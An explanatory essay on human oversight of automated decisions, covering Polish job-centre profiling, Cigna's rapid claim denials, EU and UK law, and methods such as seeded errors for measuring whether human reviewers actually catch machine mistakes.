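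In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe a program that Poland gave its job centres in 2014 to sort unemployed people into three profiles. The program took eight facts, such as age and sex, from existing records. A clerk then asked 16 questions and matched each answer to one on a fixed list, and the program calculated the profile. About a third of people were placed in the third profile, which excluded them from nearly all regular help, and they could not appeal.

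Clerks could change the profile, and about half did so at least once, but they changed only 0.58% of all profiles. A clerk could accept a profile without explanation but had to type a justification to change it, and an on-screen message warned that the system recorded every change. Clerks also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*.

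They had little time to think about it either. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for each clerk, and that December interviews averaged 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds a question. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less.

The clerks may have changed few profiles because most were right, not because they were careless. But if they corrected at least half of the errors, then at most about 1.2% of profiles were wrong. Such a low error rate is hard to believe when the questionnaire offered 22 reasons why someone might struggle to find work but left out homelessness and a criminal record.

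Clerks did use their own judgement, but mostly before the program calculated anything. One clerk said she ticked "too much competition" for a homeless person if she suspected the main problem was the lack of an address. Clerks could also make sure such a person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. The 0.58% therefore greatly understates their influence on the results. That influence didn't appear in the log of changes, and jobseekers couldn't see which answers the clerks had ticked.

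### Seconds per claim

Cigna is one of the largest health insurers in the United States. In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described a system called PxDx that Cigna uses to review bills for certain tests and treatments. Software checks whether the patient's diagnosis is on a list of those for which Cigna considers the procedure necessary. If it is, Cigna pays; otherwise the claim goes to a company doctor, because many states require a doctor's review before an insurer rejects a claim on medical grounds.

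According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said. Every month the doctors received a scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases.

Cigna responded that the report was full of errors. It said that PxDx applies to only about 50 low-cost procedures, that 94% of the claims it covers are paid automatically, and that a doctor's office can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected diagnosis code. It also said its doctors have no incentive to deny claims, since the savings go to employers and other clients. In a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), it called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It said its doctors review the procedure, the diagnosis code,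 the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim before they approve a denial.

The 94% figure doesn't measure how carefully doctors review the other 6%. The average of 1.2 seconds may be wrong, but another figure in the documents also suggests very short reviews. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. A doctor who did nothing else for 40 eight-hour days would have had at most 9.5 seconds for each claim.

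Even with more time, a doctor who compared the procedure and the diagnosis with the policy would have repeated the software's check and got the same result. To find a wrong denial, a doctor also needs evidence the software lacks, such as the patient's medical record.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no earlier record of a deficiency. An outside doctor then read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

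Baum and Laux, whose work Faas and colleagues draw on, distinguish between a person whose approval a process requires and a person who can correct its output. On this view, a doctor who approves denials as a matter of routine isn't overseeing them.

Cost helps to explain why the reviews were short. Former executives said that an ordinary denial can cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna used to pay many cheap claims without looking at them. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list, expecting to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Ordinary reviews would probably have cost more than that, so denying these claims was worthwhile only because doctors could sign the denials quickly. Cigna also expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so its doctors would rarely have learned of their mistakes.

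Patients have sued Cigna, and in 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed their claim for the unpaid benefits but let other claims proceed. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that he let them proceed in light of Cigna's own requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides were still questioning witnesses in August 2026, with the trial set for 30 November 2027. No court has yet decided how carefully the doctors reviewed insurance claims.

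### Making it possible to disagree

The number of cases per hour limits what even the best overseer can do. Suppose a caseworker has 400 minutes a day and receives 200 decisions, of which 10 are wrong. A proper check takes eight minutes and catches 60% of errors, while a two-minute skim catches 10%. Ignoring right decisions that she spoils, her choices are:

| What she does | Cases | Errors among them | Errors caught |
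|---|---|---|---|
| Skims everything | 200 | 10 | 1 |
| Properly checks a random quarter | 50 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Properly checks the riskiest quarter | 50 | 6 | 3.6 |

The last row assumes that the office can predict risk well enough for that quarter to include six of the ten errors. Skimming is the worst choice, but a manager worried about an inspection may want it because it puts a signature on every decision. With either of the other two policies, the office has to admit that nobody checked 150 of the decisions.

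Rewards also affect how overseers work. Cigna's scorecards tracked speed. Poland gave extra money to job centres with better results, and staff responded by helping the more promising jobseekers. Rewarding overseers for disagreeing would be no better, because someone with a quota of changes would change correct decisions to meet it. A fair score has to count both the errors an overseer corrects and the correct decisions she leaves alone, which requires an audit to establish the right answers.

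The Polish rule about written reasons also made it safer for clerks to accept a profile, even when they thought it was probably wrong. Suppose a clerk thinks a profile is 70% likely to be wrong. If she changes it, she has a 30% chance of making a mistake, with her name and reasons on record. If she accepts it, she will probably never hear about it again.

Dropping written reasons would make bad changes harder to find. In Green and Chen's experiment, people raised the risk above the computer's score more often for Black defendants than for white ones, and a supervisor would want to know why. A better rule is to ask for a short reason for every change and for a random sample of acceptances, and to have supervisors review both. The reason should mention something specific about the case, since "I agree with the score" takes no thought to write. If a clerk accepts 50 profiles a day and explains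 one in five, at a minute each, the explanations take her ten minutes.

Overseers also need a way to stop the system. Clerks in Polish job centres could only change individual jobseekers' profiles, not the scoring rules. In the government's evaluation, 44% of job centres reported that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed.

At Toyota, any worker on the assembly line can pull a cord to call for help, and the line stops if nobody solves the problem in time. A benefits office could similarly let any caseworker suspend automatic decisions on one type of claim after finding three similar errors, and require a manager's signature to restart them. The office would need a manual procedure ready for those claims, because caseworkers would hesitate to suspend decisions if doing so left claimants without money.

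### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the person nearest to an automated system can similarly protect the technology and the company behind it by absorbing the blame when the system fails, even if that person had little control over what happened. In her main examples, the Three Mile Island accident and Air France flight 447, she argued that public accounts focused on the operators' mistakes and paid too little attention to the systems they had to work with. Gaube and colleagues likewise warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

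The evidence that blame usually falls on the operator is mixed, and individual cases can't show how common the pattern is. The Uber crash in Tempe fits Elish's argument well, since the operator pleaded guilty and prosecutors never charged the company. Flight 447 fits less well than it did when she wrote, because in 2026 a French court held the airline and the manufacturer solely responsible, though both said they would appeal. In the Royal Majesty case, the NTSB blamed training and design as well as the ship's officers.

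In an experiment, Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people to assign blame for crashes in cars that a human and a machine controlled together. When only one had made a mistake, people put more of the blame on that one, but when both had, they blamed the human more than the machine. An overseer who misses an error is usually in the second situation, because she can miss an error only after the machine has made one.

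Organisations still have reason to hold overseers to account. In a flight simulator study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), students made fewer automation errors when they were told they would have to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. However, Mosier and colleagues (1998) found that telling professional pilots they were accountable made no clear difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

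Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on accountability and concluded that it makes people think more carefully only under certain conditions. Before making a decision, people have to know that they will need to explain it to an audience that is well informed and interested in how they reached it. They also must not know which answer the audience prefers, because they tend to give that answer if they do. The Polish clerks had good reason to think that they would have to defend only their changes, so they could easily guess that changing nothing was safe.

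Skitka's students also had gauges that were always right, so they could do what the researchers held them accountable for. An employer can likewise give overseers a duty they can meet, such as "Read the claimant's letter and the medical report in each of your 50 cases, and report any error you see twice," rather than "Make sure the software makes no mistakes." A caseworker who skips the letter is at fault if she has 50 cases, but her manager is at fault if the manager gave her 200.

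### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act places its duties on the companies that make and use AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, and stop the system safely. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions to this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

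According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The list doesn't mention time, but an overseer who has only 9.5 seconds per case arguably lacks the necessary support.

Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, the Act's term for the tendency people may have to rely on a system's output too much or without thinking. Awareness is a weak remedy. Explaining such errors to Skitka's students beforehand helped only partly, and the manual for the Royal Majesty's autopilot had warned about losing interest in a faultless system. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis from 2025, argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, does too little about design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can put a warning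 in the manual, but the employer decides how many cases each overseer gets.

These duties don't apply yet, because an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and credit, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Steptoe. The software that marks bleeds on CT scans would probably be in this group.

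Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorises. Where a company relies on consent or a contract, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. The article covers simple software as well as AI, whereas the AI Act is not meant to cover programs that only apply rules written by people. This difference matters for a system like PxDx, which Cigna describes as merely matching codes.

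EU data protection law restricts some decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so organisations are tempted to add a person who just signs them off. In guidelines from 2018, Europe's data protection authorities wrote that a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

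The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman whose loan application had failed wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A company that sells scores therefore can't avoid Article 22 just because a customer's employee has the final say. The court didn't set a percentage for "strongly", but a lender that followed the score in 99.42% of cases, the rate at which Polish clerks followed their profiles, would have trouble denying that it drew strongly on the score.

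The United Kingdom has rewritten its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Applying this test means considering, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. The Act allows solely automated decisions more widely than before, except where they use sensitive data such as health records. In return, people have a right to be told about such a decision, respond to it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Under the UK regulator's guidance on AI, reviewers must weigh the recommendation, consider the available data and be able to go against the recommendation, and must not apply it routinely.

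### Should the law require oversight that may not work?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who ran the pretrial experiments with Chen, examined 41 such policies. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require that staff keep their discretion, and some require meaningful human input. He argued that all three kinds assume, without support from the evidence, that people can reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes. If they can't, a legal duty to have oversight does harm, because it reassures the public about a flawed system and gives the agency that bought it an employee to blame.

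Green proposed reversing the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm for a decision, an agency would have to justify doing so and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case and could reject it.

Poland's experience supports him. The clerks' power to change profiles did little to fix the system, and other institutions ended it. The state audit office found profiling ineffective and potentially discriminatory. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that the data the tool used should have been set by an act of parliament, not by the government alone. The government then decided to abolish the system by December 2019. The data protection authority and civil society groups had criticised it before it started, so a review then might have prevented five years of profiling.

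Evidence gathered in advance has limits, though. Clerks might have corrected bad profiles very well in a trial that gave them plenty of time and no supervisor to fear, so agencies would need to test oversight under real caseloads and repeat the test after launch. Green's proposal also concerns governments, and private insurers don't put their claims reviews to a vote. If an agency can't meet the standard, its staff will go on deciding without the algorithm, which may be worse for the people affected.

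There is also a good case for keeping the legal duty. The patients suing Cigna rely on it, arguing that California law requires a licensed physician to decide whether care is necessary. Without such rules, a 1.2-second review would breach no duty to anyone. A legal duty also makes providers build in ways to override and stop a system, which an organisation can't easily add afterwards. And it means someone has to look at the cases of people like van Terheyden, even if it takes an appeal.

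The two positions can be combined. Article 14 already requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system. A regulator could apply that requirement by asking companies how many cases their staff check per hour, what share of wrong outputs they correct and what share of correct outputs they change to wrong ones. A company that couldn't answer would not have shown that its oversight was effective, even if its staff had signed off on many outputs.

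## Testing whether the oversight works

A company that had to answer such a regulator would probably start with a figure it already has, the share of outputs that its reviewers change. In the symbols used earlier, that share is

*ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*,

so very different desks can produce the same number. Here are three invented ones, each checking 10,000 outputs:

| | Desk A | Desk B | Desk C |
|---|---|---|---|
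| Machine's error rate | 5% | 1% | 20% |
| Detection rate | 60% | 10% | 15% |
| False override rate | 0.1% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Share of outputs changed | 3.1% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Errors before review | 500 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Errors after review | 210 | 387 | 1,708 |

Review removes more than half the errors at desk A, nearly quadruples them at desk B, and leaves most of them in place at desk C, where the machine performs badly. A low override rate can mean that the machine is good or that the reviewer is inattentive, and a high rate can mean that reviewers are changing correct outputs to wrong ones.

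Asking reviewers how much they trust the machine doesn't help much. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance on an AI explained only 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. Overall scores can mislead too. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised the share of cases in which people relied on advice appropriately, by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations didn't make people better at catching errors. People overrode 37.7% of the wrong advice with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be chance.

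### What to measure

An audit needs the detection rate, the false override rate and the time spent on each case. It also needs results for the person alone, the machine alone and the two together, because without all three nobody can tell whether the person adds anything.

Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, turn that comparison into a single number. If *Q* is a measure of performance such as accuracy, the gain from working together is

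(*Q* together − *Q* of the better one alone) / *Q* of the better one alone.

They also propose regular tests with the AI switched off, to see whether people's unaided performance is falling. They have tried their measures only in a computer simulation, but both are easy to calculate from real data.

An organisation can measure how well its reviewers judge cases without the AI by having them judge the same cases twice, a few weeks apart, once with the AI and once without, as Rosbach and colleagues did. Half the reviewers should start with the AI, so that practice doesn't favour either condition.

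*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) adds two measures that require the person to make a first judgement before she sees the advice. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which she switched to the right answer, counting only cases in which she was wrong at first and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which she kept her answer, counting only cases in which she was right at first and the advice was wrong.

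Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Highlighting the words behind the AI's answer raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%, a borderline significant difference. Relative self-reliance barely changed, from 72% to 69%. The researchers call reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI together beat both the person alone and the AI alone. Neither the group with highlighting nor the group without it met that standard, even though the researchers had chosen reviews on which the AI was right only half the time.

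An explanation can also improve one measure and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that only highlighted features, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation, so an auditor who measured only relative AI reliance would have recommended the examples.

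For oversight, however, relative self-reliance has a serious gap, because it leaves out cases in which the person and the machine make the same mistake. Suppose a machine gets 100 outputs wrong. A reviewer judging alone would get 40 of them right, and she keeps 36 of those answers after seeing the machine's. Her relative self-reliance is 90%, but her detection rate is 36%. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, finds little research on whether they are valid across fields. These measures help explain a poor detection rate but can't replace it.

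### How many errors a test needs

The difficulty in measuring a detection rate is finding enough errors. To estimate a rate near *p* within a margin *E*, with 95% confidence, an auditor needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *E*²

errors. For a rate near 80% and a margin of 5 percentage points, that is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or 246. A margin of 10 points takes only 62, and a margin of 2.5 points takes nearly 1,000.

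If the machine is wrong in 1% of cases, finding 246 errors takes about 24,600 ordinary cases. Someone has to establish the right answer in each case to identify the errors, which would take 4,100 hours at ten minutes per case.

Auditors can avoid most of the work of deciding cases again by seeding, which means placing known errors among real cases. The test may still have to be long. Reviewers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so a test in which every fifth case is wrong doesn't measure how well they do their real work. An auditor who keeps seeds at 1% of cases still has to run the test over 24,600 cases.

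The formula also treats the seeds as independent. If one reviewer handles most of the 246, the result describes her and not the desk.

The best source of seeds is the machine's own past errors, but the auditor shouldn't use only the ones reviewers reported. Those are probably easier to catch, so a test built from them will overstate the detection rate. Errors found through appeals, complaints and blind re-examination of random cases make a fairer set. Some seeds should also be of kinds the machine has never produced, such as a decision that looks correct but follows a rule that changed last month. The auditor should report the results for these separately, because they are the best available evidence of how reviewers will cope with the next version of the machine.

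A seed must not hurt anyone if the reviewer misses it. Anthropic's test commands, for example, would not have run even if approved. A hospital could put an old scan with a known outcome in the queue under an invented patient's name, and have software remove the report before any doctor acts on it. It should not attach a false result to a real patient, because another doctor might read it before it is removed. The hospital also has to account for the time reviewers spend on invented patients while real ones wait.

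### What airports have learned

Airports have used threat image projection for over 20 years. The method adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that it makes threats less rare, gives screeners regular feedback and measures their performance. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who find too few of these images to retrain and pass a test before they work again.

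At one European airport, screeners found 88% of the inserted threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 of the airport's screeners to rate 600 of the images, and the screeners judged 34% unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, and in others it lay where no terrorist would put it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The screeners judged 65% of the images with loose items in a tray unrealistic, but only 8% of those with a packed bag.

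Unrealistic images should be easier to spot, so the 88% probably overstates how many real threats screeners would find. If screeners caught every unrealistic image, they caught about 82% of the realistic ones. The scores are more useful for comparing people, because screeners who find more inserted threats also do better on a separate certification test.

The study didn't test whether the method makes screeners better at finding real threats, and hardly anyone could, because real threats are so rare. The method has some support from a 2007 laboratory study, in which Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed fewer rare targets after short bursts of frequent ones with feedback.

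Tests with inserted images have shown two further limits at American airports. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016) examined how the Transportation Security Administration used its test data. HSToday reports that airports' results on inserted images were incomplete in every year from 2009 to 2014, partly because the software couldn't upload them automatically. The images also test only whether a screener reads an X-ray correctly. In 2015 the DHS OIG, the inspector general responsible for the agency, described undercover tests of whole checkpoints at eight airports, which exposed failures in equipment and procedures as well as human error. A review desk likewise needs an occasional test that follows an error through the whole process to see whether the reviewer's correction reaches the claimant or patient.

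### Objections to seeding

Seeded errors may make reviewers trust the machine less than they should. If 3% of its outputs are wrong and the auditor seeds errors in another 2%, reviewers see errors in 5% and may start to override good outputs. Telling them afterwards which errors were seeded should limit this. The auditor can also check for it by comparing how often reviewers override correct outputs before and during the test. Some loss of trust does no harm if it leads to more checking, as it did for the students in Manzey's experiment who had seen their aid fail.

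Reviewers may also learn to spot the seeds instead of the errors, the same risk that badly placed guns create. Using each seed only once and writing it in the machine's usual style makes this harder. The best safeguard is to compare how often reviewers catch seeds with how often they catch real errors in a blind sample of ordinary cases. If they catch 80% of the seeds but only 50% of the real errors, the auditor needs better seeds.

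A harder problem is that people behave differently when they know they are being tested. The radiologists described earlier missed fewer cancers in a test session than in ordinary work, though cancers were also far more common in the session. An employer can hide which cases are seeds, but secretly testing staff for months would damage its relations with them. A reasonable compromise is to announce the programme and run it permanently at a low rate. Knowing that any case might be a seed may keep people careful, which is a benefit, but the measured rate would then hold only while the programme continues.

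### A complete audit

The data in this example are invented. A housing agency uses software to draft a decision to approve or refuse each claim for help with rent. Caseworkers check every draft against the file. In three months they check 24,000 drafts, spending an average of four minutes on each (1,600 hours in all), and change 840 of them (3.5%).

The auditors first need correct answers, so senior staff decide a random 500 of the claims the software refused and 1,000 of those it approved. They don't see the drafts, and they get a second opinion whenever they disagree with the software. In these samples, 8% of the refusals and 3.2% of the approvals were wrong, which suggests about 320 wrong refusals and 640 wrong approvals over the whole three months. The senior staff also decide the 840 claims that caseworkers changed, which are mixed in with the others so that nobody can tell which they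 are. At 11 minutes a claim, these 2,340 decisions take about 430 hours.

| Software's draft | Drafts | Wrong | Corrected by caseworkers | Right drafts they spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 4,000 | 320 | 220 | 300 | 400 |
| Approve | 20,000 | 640 | 230 | 90 | 500 |
| Total | 24,000 | 960 | 450 | 390 | 900 |

Caseworkers catch 47% of the software's errors (the detection rate) and wrongly change 1.7% of its correct decisions (the false override rate). When they decide a sample of claims without seeing a draft, they get 9% wrong. The software alone gets 4% wrong, and the software with caseworker review gets 3.75% wrong. The gain in accuracy is about 0.3% by Di Santi and Florida's formula. Review removes 60 errors in three months, or one for every 27 hours of work.

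Over the same period the auditors seed 246 errors, and caseworkers catch 114 of them, or 46%. That is close to the 47% for real errors, so the seeded errors seem about as hard to catch as real ones. But caseworkers catch only 15 of the 60 seeded errors of a new kind, or 25%.

The check works very differently on the two kinds of draft. When caseworkers review refusals, they add a net 80 errors, and when they review approvals, they remove a net 140. Combining the two in the totals makes the check look almost worthless. A manager who considered the number of errors alone would keep only the review of approvals.

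That would ignore the harm each error does. A family wrongly refused may lose its home, while a wrong approval costs the agency money, some of which it can recover. Suppose the agency decides that a wrong refusal is five times as bad, and scores it as 5 and a wrong approval as 1:

| Policy | Wrong refusals | Wrong approvals | Total errors | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 320 | 640 | 960 | 2,240 |
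| Review everything, as now | 190 | 710 | 900 | 1,660 |
| Review refusals only | 100 | 940 | 1,040 | 1,440 |

The verdict is to redesign the check by keeping it for refusals and removing it for approvals. This increases total errors but reduces the harm, and it saves the agency 1,333 hours. The verdict depends on how many times as bad a wrong refusal is as a wrong approval, a weight which no audit can determine. Reviewing refusals is worthwhile if the weight is at least 1.4, and reviewing approvals does more good than harm only if it is less than about 2.6. An agency that chose a weight of 2 would have reason to keep both reviews.

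The agency can use 533 of the saved hours to give each refusal 12 minutes instead of four. Because caseworkers overturn 300 correct refusals, it can also ask them to name the document that shows a claimant qualifies before they overturn one. Neither change is certain to work, so the agency has to test the new arrangement too. It should keep having caseworkers decide a random sample of approvals without seeing the software's decision, because otherwise nobody would notice if the software got worse.

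An office that can't do all this should at least have experts decide again the cases where reviewers overrode the system. Comparing the right overrides with the wrong ones shows whether review does more good than harm, but not how many errors reviewers miss.

### Writing it down, and testing again

The results are soon out of date if nobody has to act on them. Gaube and colleagues offer a template for recording who does what, which they developed from a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. It first describes the task, the AI system, the people who use it and their organisation. For each kind of oversight it then describes the goals, tools, staff and rules, and how overseers monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene. For the housing agency, the core of it might look like this:

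| Oversight | Role | Signals | Threshold | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Caseworker | Claim file and the software's draft refusal | A document in the file contradicts the draft | Approve the claim and report the type of error |
| Systemic | Quality manager | Seeds, re-decided overrides, blind sample of approvals | Caseworkers catch under 60% of wrong refusals, or over 5% of sampled approvals are wrong | Stop automatic decisions on the affected type of claim |
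| Compliance | Compliance officer | Audit reports, appeals and complaints | A required test is overdue, or a breach lasts two months | Suspend the software until it passes a new test |

Gaube and colleagues tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin pumps and head CT scans. In the hiring case, filling it in showed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. But that example leaves intervention to the overseers' discretion and sets no numerical limit. A completed template can therefore describe oversight that catches nothing, which is why the housing agency's version includes measured thresholds. Gaube and colleagues list testing whether oversight works as an open problem in the field.

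In their CT example, senior staff review the system weekly or monthly, and also after incidents, sudden shifts in performance and software updates. The housing agency could use a similar schedule, with different tests for different changes. A new version of the software may make fewer errors but of a new kind, so the agency should test it with a fresh blind sample and new seeds. It should also test new caseworkers with their own seeds, because the old detection rate was measured on their predecessors. If claims double but the number of staff stays the same, caseworkers will have six minutes for each refusal instead of 12, and the agency should measure both detection and false overrides again.

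A repeat test can be smaller if it only has to reveal a large difference in the detection rate. About 90 seeded wrong refusals before the change and 90 after it give an 80% chance of noticing a fall from 70% to 50%. For the same chance of noticing a fall from 70% to 65%, the agency would need nearly 1,400 each time.
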